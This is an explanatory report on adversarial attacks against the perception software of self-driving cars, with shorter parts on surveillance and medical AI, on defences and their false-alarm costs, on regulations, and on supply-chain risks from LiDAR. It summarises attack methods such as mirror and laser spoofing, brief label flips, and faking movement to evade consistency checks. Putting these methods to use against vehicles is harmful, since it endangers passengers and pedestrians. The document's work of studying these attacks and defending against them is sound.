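Prediction software estimates where an object will be in a few seconds, so it can turn a small error into a large one. If a false measurement moves a neighbouring car sideways by half a metre over half a second, the software may calculate a sideways speed of 1 metre per second. Its prediction for three seconds later is then off by

1 m/s × 3 s = 3 metres

which is almost the width of a lane. The car might brake for a lane change that the other driver never intended.

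Zhang, Luo and colleagues produced similar effects with recorded driving data. In one example, they changed a car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker dropped the car and started tracking a motorcycle, which had too little history for a prediction. In another, they added an error of less than a metre to the vehicle's own position, and the software predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards it.

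An attacker may not need a moving device to create false movement. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), a fixed pattern shifted an object's detected position as the viewing angle changed. The tracker received these shifts as smooth, believable movement, and the simulated car braked unnecessarily.

The same software can amplify some errors and suppress others. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tested false data that one vehicle sends to another. In simulated drives, a phantom car cutting in made the victim vehicle slow to 18 km/h, and hiding real objects led to collisions at 12.3 and 13.5 km/h. But the tracker smoothed out one very small false shift almost entirely, and in another case the phantom cut in so far ahead that the planner did not react.

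### Test systems that are simpler than cars

Researchers often connect a published detector, tracker and prediction model and use them in place of a car. According to Zhang, Luo and colleagues, such a system can leave out details that determine whether an attack works. Apollo, for example, uses the neural prediction model that earlier studies attacked, but only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. It also smooths the paths of objects and may make no prediction for one that is barely moving. An attack that makes a parked car appear to pull out might therefore have no effect on Apollo.

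That review covers only driving systems with separate modules, but some newer systems use one large model for most of the work. *ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked two versions of such a model, Alpamayo, in closed-loop simulation. Successful attacks added about three or four collisions, and the newer version was harder to disrupt. Sometimes an attack replaced one failure with another because the simulated car was already driving badly. Conclusions about trackers and planners may not apply to these models, so researchers need to test the models separately.

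The evidence also covers a limited range of physical conditions. Khan and colleagues found that only 15 of 48 studies included real-world tests, and fewer still covered different kinds of weather. None of the 48 examined slow damage, such as malware that gradually corrupts a LiDAR unit's calibration. The mirror tests in *Seeing is Deceiving* took place at low speed, in clear, dry weather, with one family of LiDAR sensors. Rain could make a mirror less effective but also make the car's sensors less reliable.

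### Real incidents: eggs and traffic cones

News and web searches for attacks on the LiDAR of vehicles in service found vandalism but no spoofing. In Denver, police believe one man has egged Waymo robotaxis at least 30 times since September 2026 (Stumpf, *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*). He traps the cars behind traffic cones, throws eggs at them and leaves (Police1, *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times*, 2026).

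Tangermann (2026) explains in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* that Waymo's cars stop because their software treats the cones as marking a no-go zone. Waymo puts the total cost at about $2,000, and prosecutors declined to bring charges because they saw no damage. Other people have slashed robotaxis' tyres or set the cars on fire. In July 2026, Los Angeles police arrested a man for allegedly attacking a Waymo car in East Hollywood (MyNewsLA, *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo*, 2026).

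The car's sensors detect a real cone correctly, and the attacker exploits the rule for what the car does next. Someone who only wants to stop a robotaxi therefore seems to have little reason to use a laser. Sato and colleagues suggest that an attacker might do so anyway because an attack on the sensors could damage public trust in the technology itself. A removal attack could also cause a collision, which a cone in front of a stationary car cannot.

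Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million autonomous miles, so the lack of known spoofing cases suggests that such attacks are rare, but not that they would fail. Some attacks may also go unreported, because a car that brakes for a phantom obstacle looks much like one with an ordinary fault, and a company that found evidence of an attack might not publish it.

It is not known whether anyone has used patterned clothing to get past surveillance AI at a guarded site. The reports of heat cloaks in Ukraine concern human drone operators rather than AI. There also seems to be no documented case of an attack on a patient that worked by deceiving medical AI.

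### Accidents cause the same errors

Sunlight, glass buildings, hissing lorry brakes and changed scanner settings can cause many of these errors without an attacker. Accidental errors affect far more journeys and scans than attacks do. Waymo's fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, so an error that occurred once in a million miles would happen about four times a week. Companies have good reason to fix these errors even if they expect no attacks.

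An attacker can make a rare error much more dangerous by choosing when it happens. If low sun blinds a camera 1% of the time, and pedestrians are no more likely to step into the road then, the camera will be blind for about 1% of crossings. An attacker can wait to blind it until someone is crossing, so a low accident rate offers little reassurance to anyone with reason to expect an attack.

### Who would attack, and who would notice?

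The three sectors differ in who might want to deceive the sensors and how easily they could reach them.

| Sector | Likely attackers | Access they need | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Vandals, opponents of robotaxis, criminals who want to stop a car, or armed forces | A place near the road, or brief access to the car | Passengers, other drivers or the company's remote staff |
| Surveillance | Intruders, smugglers, protesters or soldiers | A route through the camera's view, and ideally a similar AI model to practise on | A guard who is watching the screen, or a second type of alarm |
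| Medicine | Dishonest staff, people who profit from a false diagnosis, or network intruders | The patient's stored images, the scanner or the ward | A clinician, or the patient when treatment fails |

Attackers can easily reach roads, but an attack on a car's sensors has to keep working as the car moves. Its effects are also public, and a crash brings police and investigators, who can examine the recorded sensor data.

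Surveillance experiments are in some ways closer to real use, because the camera usually stays still and the attacker can prepare the clothing in advance. Distance and the length of the approach are bigger problems for the attacker, although a site with many false alarms may require several detections before it alerts a guard. If the clothing works, security staff may have no alarm to investigate.

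Attacks on stored medical images should carry over best, because the attacker changes the same kind of file the hospital's AI model reads. Rain and movement cannot spoil the change, which has to work only once. The attacker still needs access to the file, and a doctor may compare the AI result with the patient's symptoms. But the CT scans that Mirsky and colleagues altered deceived radiologists too, so the first sign of an attack could be a patient whose illness gets worse months later.

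## Which system-wide defences work, and what do the rules require?

Software that compares several scans or several sensors can stop many simple attacks. However, attackers who know about a check can often get around it, and even rare false alarms are a problem in a car that runs the check all day. The main rules in force in December 2026 mostly concern networks, software and company procedures. Some are broad enough to cover a false laser echo, but none sets a test for one.

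### Does the object move as it should?

A real car rarely appears out of nowhere 10 metres ahead, so *ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) detects fake objects by tracing an object's LiDAR points back through earlier scans. If a supposed car has no plausible history in those scans, the software treats it as fake. On the nuScenes driving data, the method detected more than 85% of injected objects with a false-alarm rate below 10%.

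*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) compares the label a camera-based detector gives an object with how the object moves. If a box labelled "person" grows and crosses the image as a car would, the label is probably wrong. The method detected 99% of attacks designed to evade it, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Few defences do this well against an attacker who knows how they work. To evade this one, the attacker has to fake a path that fits both the false label and the speed of the victim's car.

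Neither check helps much if an attacker hides a pedestrian from the first scan, because there is no earlier track to compare against. Attackers can also create believable movement, as the fixed pattern in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* did.

### Real objects cast LiDAR shadows

On flat ground, the shadow that a solid object leaves in the point cloud has a length of

shadow length = distance × object height / (sensor height − object height)

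If a LiDAR unit is 2 metres above the road, a child 1 metre tall who stands 10 metres away casts a shadow 10 metres long. A phantom made of a few false points has little or no shadow, because most of the real pulses still reach the road behind it.

*Shadow-Catcher* (Hau, Demetriou and colleagues, 2021) checks whether each detected object has the right kind of shadow. It was more than 94% accurate for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and it held up against attacks designed to confuse it. But if it wrongly flagged even 5% of real objects, a car scanning ten objects ten times a second would get about five false alarms a second.

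*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* describes a similar check, which cut the average success rate of injection attacks from about 80% to 5.5%. But the attackers it considered could inject far fewer points than newer equipment can. With thousands of false points, an attacker could replace most of the real echoes within the outline of a car, which could also give the phantom car a convincing shadow.

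### How far apart can two sensors be?

Khan and colleagues list the lack of defences that check whether sensors agree as one of the main gaps in the research. The basic check is simple. The software compares two measurements of the same thing and raises an alarm if the difference is too large:

alarm if |LiDAR distance − camera distance| > threshold

Choosing the threshold is difficult. Suppose a camera's distance estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and the LiDAR's error is negligible. A threshold of 6 metres would raise a false alarm in about 0.27% of comparisons. Raising the threshold to 7.8 metres cuts this to 1 in 10,000, but an attacker can then shift a car's apparent position by more than 7 metres without setting off the alarm. In the example from Hallyburton and colleagues, the false points shifted a car's apparent position by about 7 metres.

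The best recent result comes from the comparison with inertial sensors in *D-SLAMSpoof*, where only about 4% of the alarms were false. But that figure depends on how common attacks were in the test, and attacks are so extremely rare on real roads that nearly all of the alarms there would be false.

Attackers have adapted to checks between sensors by making the false readings match, as with the frustum attack and the altered traffic cone.

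### Thirty-six false alarms in ten hours

Suppose a check runs 10 times a second and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks. In ten hours of driving, the number of false alarms is

10 × 3,600 × 10 / 10,000 = 36

A fleet of 4,000 cars, each driven ten hours a day, would have 144,000 false alarms a day. If the fleet were attacked once every million hours of driving, there would be about 3.6 million false alarms for each attack.

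Few published checks come close to a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. The infrared check by Kühr and colleagues does slightly better, with two false alarms in about 27,000 images, but it would still raise about 27 false alarms in ten hours. A check with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise 18,000 in the same time.

The software can wait for two alarms in a row before reacting, which adds a delay of a tenth of a second. If false alarms were independent, this would reduce them from 36 in ten hours to about one in 2,800 hours. The real improvement would be much smaller, because a puddle or a glass wall can cause the same error in many successive scans.

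The car's response to an alarm also matters. Thirty-six extra checks of a patch of road would cause almost no disruption, but 36 emergency stops would make the car unusable and could cause crashes.

### Training a model on attacks

Adversarial training usually involves searching a limited range of changes to each training example for the one that causes the largest error, then training the model to give the right answer on the changed example.

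Progress has been slow even on the simple task of classifying the tiny photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained models on this dataset, and their best one classified 74% of the photographs correctly under a standard set of strong attacks. The best ordinary models get nearly all of the unaltered photographs right.

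The main weakness of training is that it protects mostly against alterations like those in the training data. The universal cold patch, for example, regained some of its effect when the attackers recalculated it. Training has no separate false-alarm rate, because its side effect is extra mistakes on ordinary images.

Tests against adaptive attackers matter for every defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got round 13 published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, although the researchers who proposed those defences had tried to test them against such attackers. The repairs to thermal cameras' processing and the filters for ultrasound models have not yet been tested against such attackers.

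### Guarantees within a stated limit

A certified defence offers a mathematical guarantee that no alteration below a certain size can change the model's answer. The best-known method is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The model classifies many copies of an image with random noise added, and the most common answer wins. With two possible answers, the guarantee covers changes up to

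limit = noise level × z

where z depends on how often the copies agree. It is 1 if 84% of them give the same answer and 2 if 97.7% do. With a noise level of 0.25 and 97.7% agreement, the limit is 0.5.

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. In an ultrasound image of 256 × 256 pixels, a limit of 0.5 would let an attacker change every pixel by only about half a grey level out of 255. A lamp that brightened 400 pixels by half the full range would cause a change of size 10, twenty times the limit. This kind of guarantee therefore works much better against faint digital noise than against physical attacks.

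Smoothing also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed model classified 67% of unaltered images correctly, compared with about 76% for an ordinary model of the same design. They could guarantee a correct answer for 49% of images at a limit of 0.5.

Attackers can't break the guarantee, but they can make a larger change than it covers. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) did this in *Breaking Certified Defenses*, using smooth changes that people would hardly notice. The models gave wrong answers and issued strong guarantees for them, so a guarantee doesn't show that an image is genuine.

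*COMMIT* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to models that combine a camera with LiDAR. It guarantees their results when an object turns or shifts by a limited amount, which is closer to what happens on a road. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who injects thousands of LiDAR points.

### What should a car do when its sensors disagree?

If the software can't tell which sensor is right, the car can slow down until it could stop within the distance it can still check reliably:

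distance needed = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking)

A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared should drive no faster than about 49 km/h if it can rely on its sensors only to 20 metres. If it can rely on them only to 10 metres, the limit is about 32 km/h. The removal attack at 60 km/h still hid the pedestrian in 85% of cases between 10 and 20 metres, so the lower speed would be safer.

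No published road test seems to have tried such a fallback against a sensor attack and reported its false-alarm rate. A crash that involved no attack shows how a fallback can go wrong. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, but its software misjudged the collision. It then pulled over, as its fallback required, and dragged her about 6 metres.

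In December 2025, a power cut in the same city turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for confirmation to a remote worker. So many requests arrived at once that replies were late, and stopped cars blocked streets. Waymo said its cars had passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that day without trouble.

An attacker can also trigger the fallback deliberately. A car that slows down whenever its sensors disagree is harder for an attacker to crash but easier to stop, as happened with traffic cones in Denver. The added safety is usually worth the extra stops if remote staff can get the car moving again and no single cause can stop a whole fleet.

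### Do the rules cover a false signal?

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Networks and software | False physical signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding in the EU, Japan and other places that apply it, but not in the US | Covered in detail | Sensor interference is a listed threat, with no set test |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Voluntary standard | Covered | Covered if the company's own risk analysis includes them |
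| US medical device law, section 524B | Binding for new applications for connected devices | Covered | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Postponed for high-risk systems | Covered | Covered in principle, but not directly for cars |

UN Regulation 155 has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024. It requires manufacturers to manage cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life, including risks from suppliers, and to be able to detect and respond to attacks. An annex lists threats that every manufacturer has to consider, including "interference with short range wireless systems or sensors", which could include a laser aimed at a LiDAR unit. But the annex's countermeasure for this threat is security controls for systems with remote access, which would do nothing against a laser.

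ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard from 2021, describes how to do this kind of risk analysis without prescribing particular defences. One of its methods rates an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment it needs. A company could therefore reasonably rate an attack with a tracking laser as unlikely and accept the risk, but that rating would be harder to justify for an attack with a $60 mirror.

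A mirror used to deceive a sensor may also fall between safety and cybersecurity standards, because it doesn't interfere with any electronics. ISO 21448 covers dangers from the normal limits of sensors, such as reflections from a glass building, but leaves deliberate attacks to cybersecurity standards. A sensible manufacturer would test the mirror under both.

In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied since March 2023 to new medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. Manufacturers must plan how to handle newly found weaknesses, provide security updates and list the device's software components. These requirements address software flaws in infusion pumps well, but they do much less to protect a drop counter from infrared light. Hospitals can also keep using scanners that the FDA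 cleared before the law took effect.

The FDA addressed the problem more directly in January 2025, when it published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. The draft identifies inputs altered to mislead a model as a threat that manufacturers should address. But guidance is only a recommendation, and the draft sets no minimum level of resistance for models.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, the most direct of these rules, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to change their results, including adversarial examples. It also requires resilience to errors in the system's surroundings, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. The wording is broad enough to cover a heat lamp or a patterned coat used to deceive a system.

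The Act leaves cars to the EU's separate vehicle rules. The EU need only take requirements such as Article 15 into account when it writes those rules in future. Medical AI counts as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment, and so do some systems that detect people at borders. A thermal alarm that only detects someone's presence at a private warehouse probably does not.

The rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as border control, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

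### When the supplier is the suspected attacker

Malware inside a LiDAR unit can change the point cloud after the unit has checked the incoming light, so pulse fingerprinting does not protect against it. Miroslav Pajic of Duke University demonstrated this for the broadcaster CNBC. Compromised units reported objects that did not exist and failed to report real ones, according to Quartz (2026). The demonstrations show what such malware could do, but they are not evidence that a manufacturer has installed it.

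US concern centres on Chinese companies, which control about 80% of the global LiDAR market, according to *Moolenaar Cosponsors the SAFE LiDAR Act* (2026), from the House Select Committee on China. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, warns that the sensors collect sensitive data and could harm transport "at the touch of a button". The committee also says that in one case, Chinese-connected vehicles sent about 90% of their data packets to China. Whole vehicles have their own internet connections, so this case is weak evidence about LiDAR units.

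Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, is reportedly examining whether Chinese LiDAR units have security weaknesses. Gizmodo's *U.S. Government Lab Reportedly Probing Chinese Lidar Security Risks* attributes this to an August 2026 TechCrunch report, which cited two unnamed sources. They said that one or more electric or self-driving vehicle companies were paying for the work. The laboratory told TechCrunch it was not "at liberty to discuss" the project. No findings are public, so the review is not yet evidence for or against the security of these units.

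Hesai's chief executive, David Li, says the company's sensors can't store data and therefore can't send it to China. Moolenaar doubts this and points to hidden access routes found in Chinese robots, according to the House Select Committee on China's *ICYMI* (2026). In an earlier reply to US lawmakers, Hesai said that the testing organisations TÜV Rheinland and Dekra had taken apart two of its models, and that both had confirmed the units could not store images or transmit data wirelessly. Hesai also cited its certification under ISO/SAE 21434.

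The tests are good evidence that the sensor itself doesn't secretly transmit pictures, but they don't settle whether someone could change its software. A LiDAR unit is wired to the car's computer, which usually has an internet connection, so an update can reach the unit that way. The certification covers how the company manages security, so it does not show that a particular unit is free of malware.

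One supplier can cause wide disruption even by accident. In 2024, a leap-year bug in a Hesai software update froze all of the company's sensors on the same day, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon calls this Chinese firm a military company*. Li says Hesai fixed the bug within a day. OECD's *Hesai Lidar Malfunction Disrupts US Autonomous Fleets Amid National Security Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that it disrupted several US fleets for more than 24 hours.

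A carmaker can reduce this risk by testing each update on a few cars first and by using a second sensor from another company. Digital signatures would stop an outsider from installing false software, but not the manufacturer, who holds the signing key.

### Bans and proposed bans

A restriction on the US military's use of certain foreign LiDAR took effect on 30 June 2026, according to sUAS News' *Section 164 Is Here* (2026). The proposed SAFE LiDAR Act, the US House of Representatives' *Stopping Adversaries From Exploiting LiDAR Act of 2025* (2025), would go much further and bar new commercial use three years after becoming law. Operators of critical infrastructure could not bring in new systems from the day it became law and would have five years to replace old ones. Products already in use before the commercial ban could stay, and the government could grant waivers or delay the ban if other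 suppliers could not meet demand.

The bill was still in committee in August 2026, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025). It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first. A narrower Senate bill from March 2026 would deny Transportation Department contracts and grants to organisations that use certain foreign LiDAR. It was referred to committee, according to GovInfo's *Securing Infrastructure from Adversaries Act of 2026* (2026).

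For carmakers, the main objection is price. According to Gizmodo, Rivian's chief executive, RJ Scaringe, said that among sensors costing a few hundred dollars, "all the real choices are coming out of China". Rivian has considered making LiDAR units in the United States with Chinese technology. The SAFE LiDAR Act would block new partnerships of this kind as soon as it became law, unless the Chinese owner gave up the technology entirely. Inspectors could watch a factory in the United States, but they could not learn what the software does from that alone.

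Hesai is also fighting its place on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. On 18 August 2026, an appeals court ruled that the Pentagon had violated Hesai's right to due process when it relisted the company, according to Morgan Lewis' *Section 1260H Listings Affiliate Past Performance and Best Value Awards* (2026). The court left the listing in place for now. Before making a new final decision, the Pentagon must show Hesai the unclassified evidence and give it time to respond, as Yicai (2026) reports. The case concerns alleged military ties, which Hesai denies, so neither the listing nor the ruling is evidence of whether its sensors are secure.

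CSIS's *Mapping a Trade Tool Kit for National and Economic Security* warns that links between Chinese companies and the state can be hard to establish, and that unsupported claims may raise tensions without making the United States safer. Supporters of a ban can reply that a hidden weakness may be almost impossible to find before someone uses it, and that replacing sensors in a crisis would take years. That argument is reasonable for critical infrastructure, where a simultaneous failure would do the most harm. A ban would not protect a car from a roadside laser, or from an intruder who broke into an American supplier's update system.
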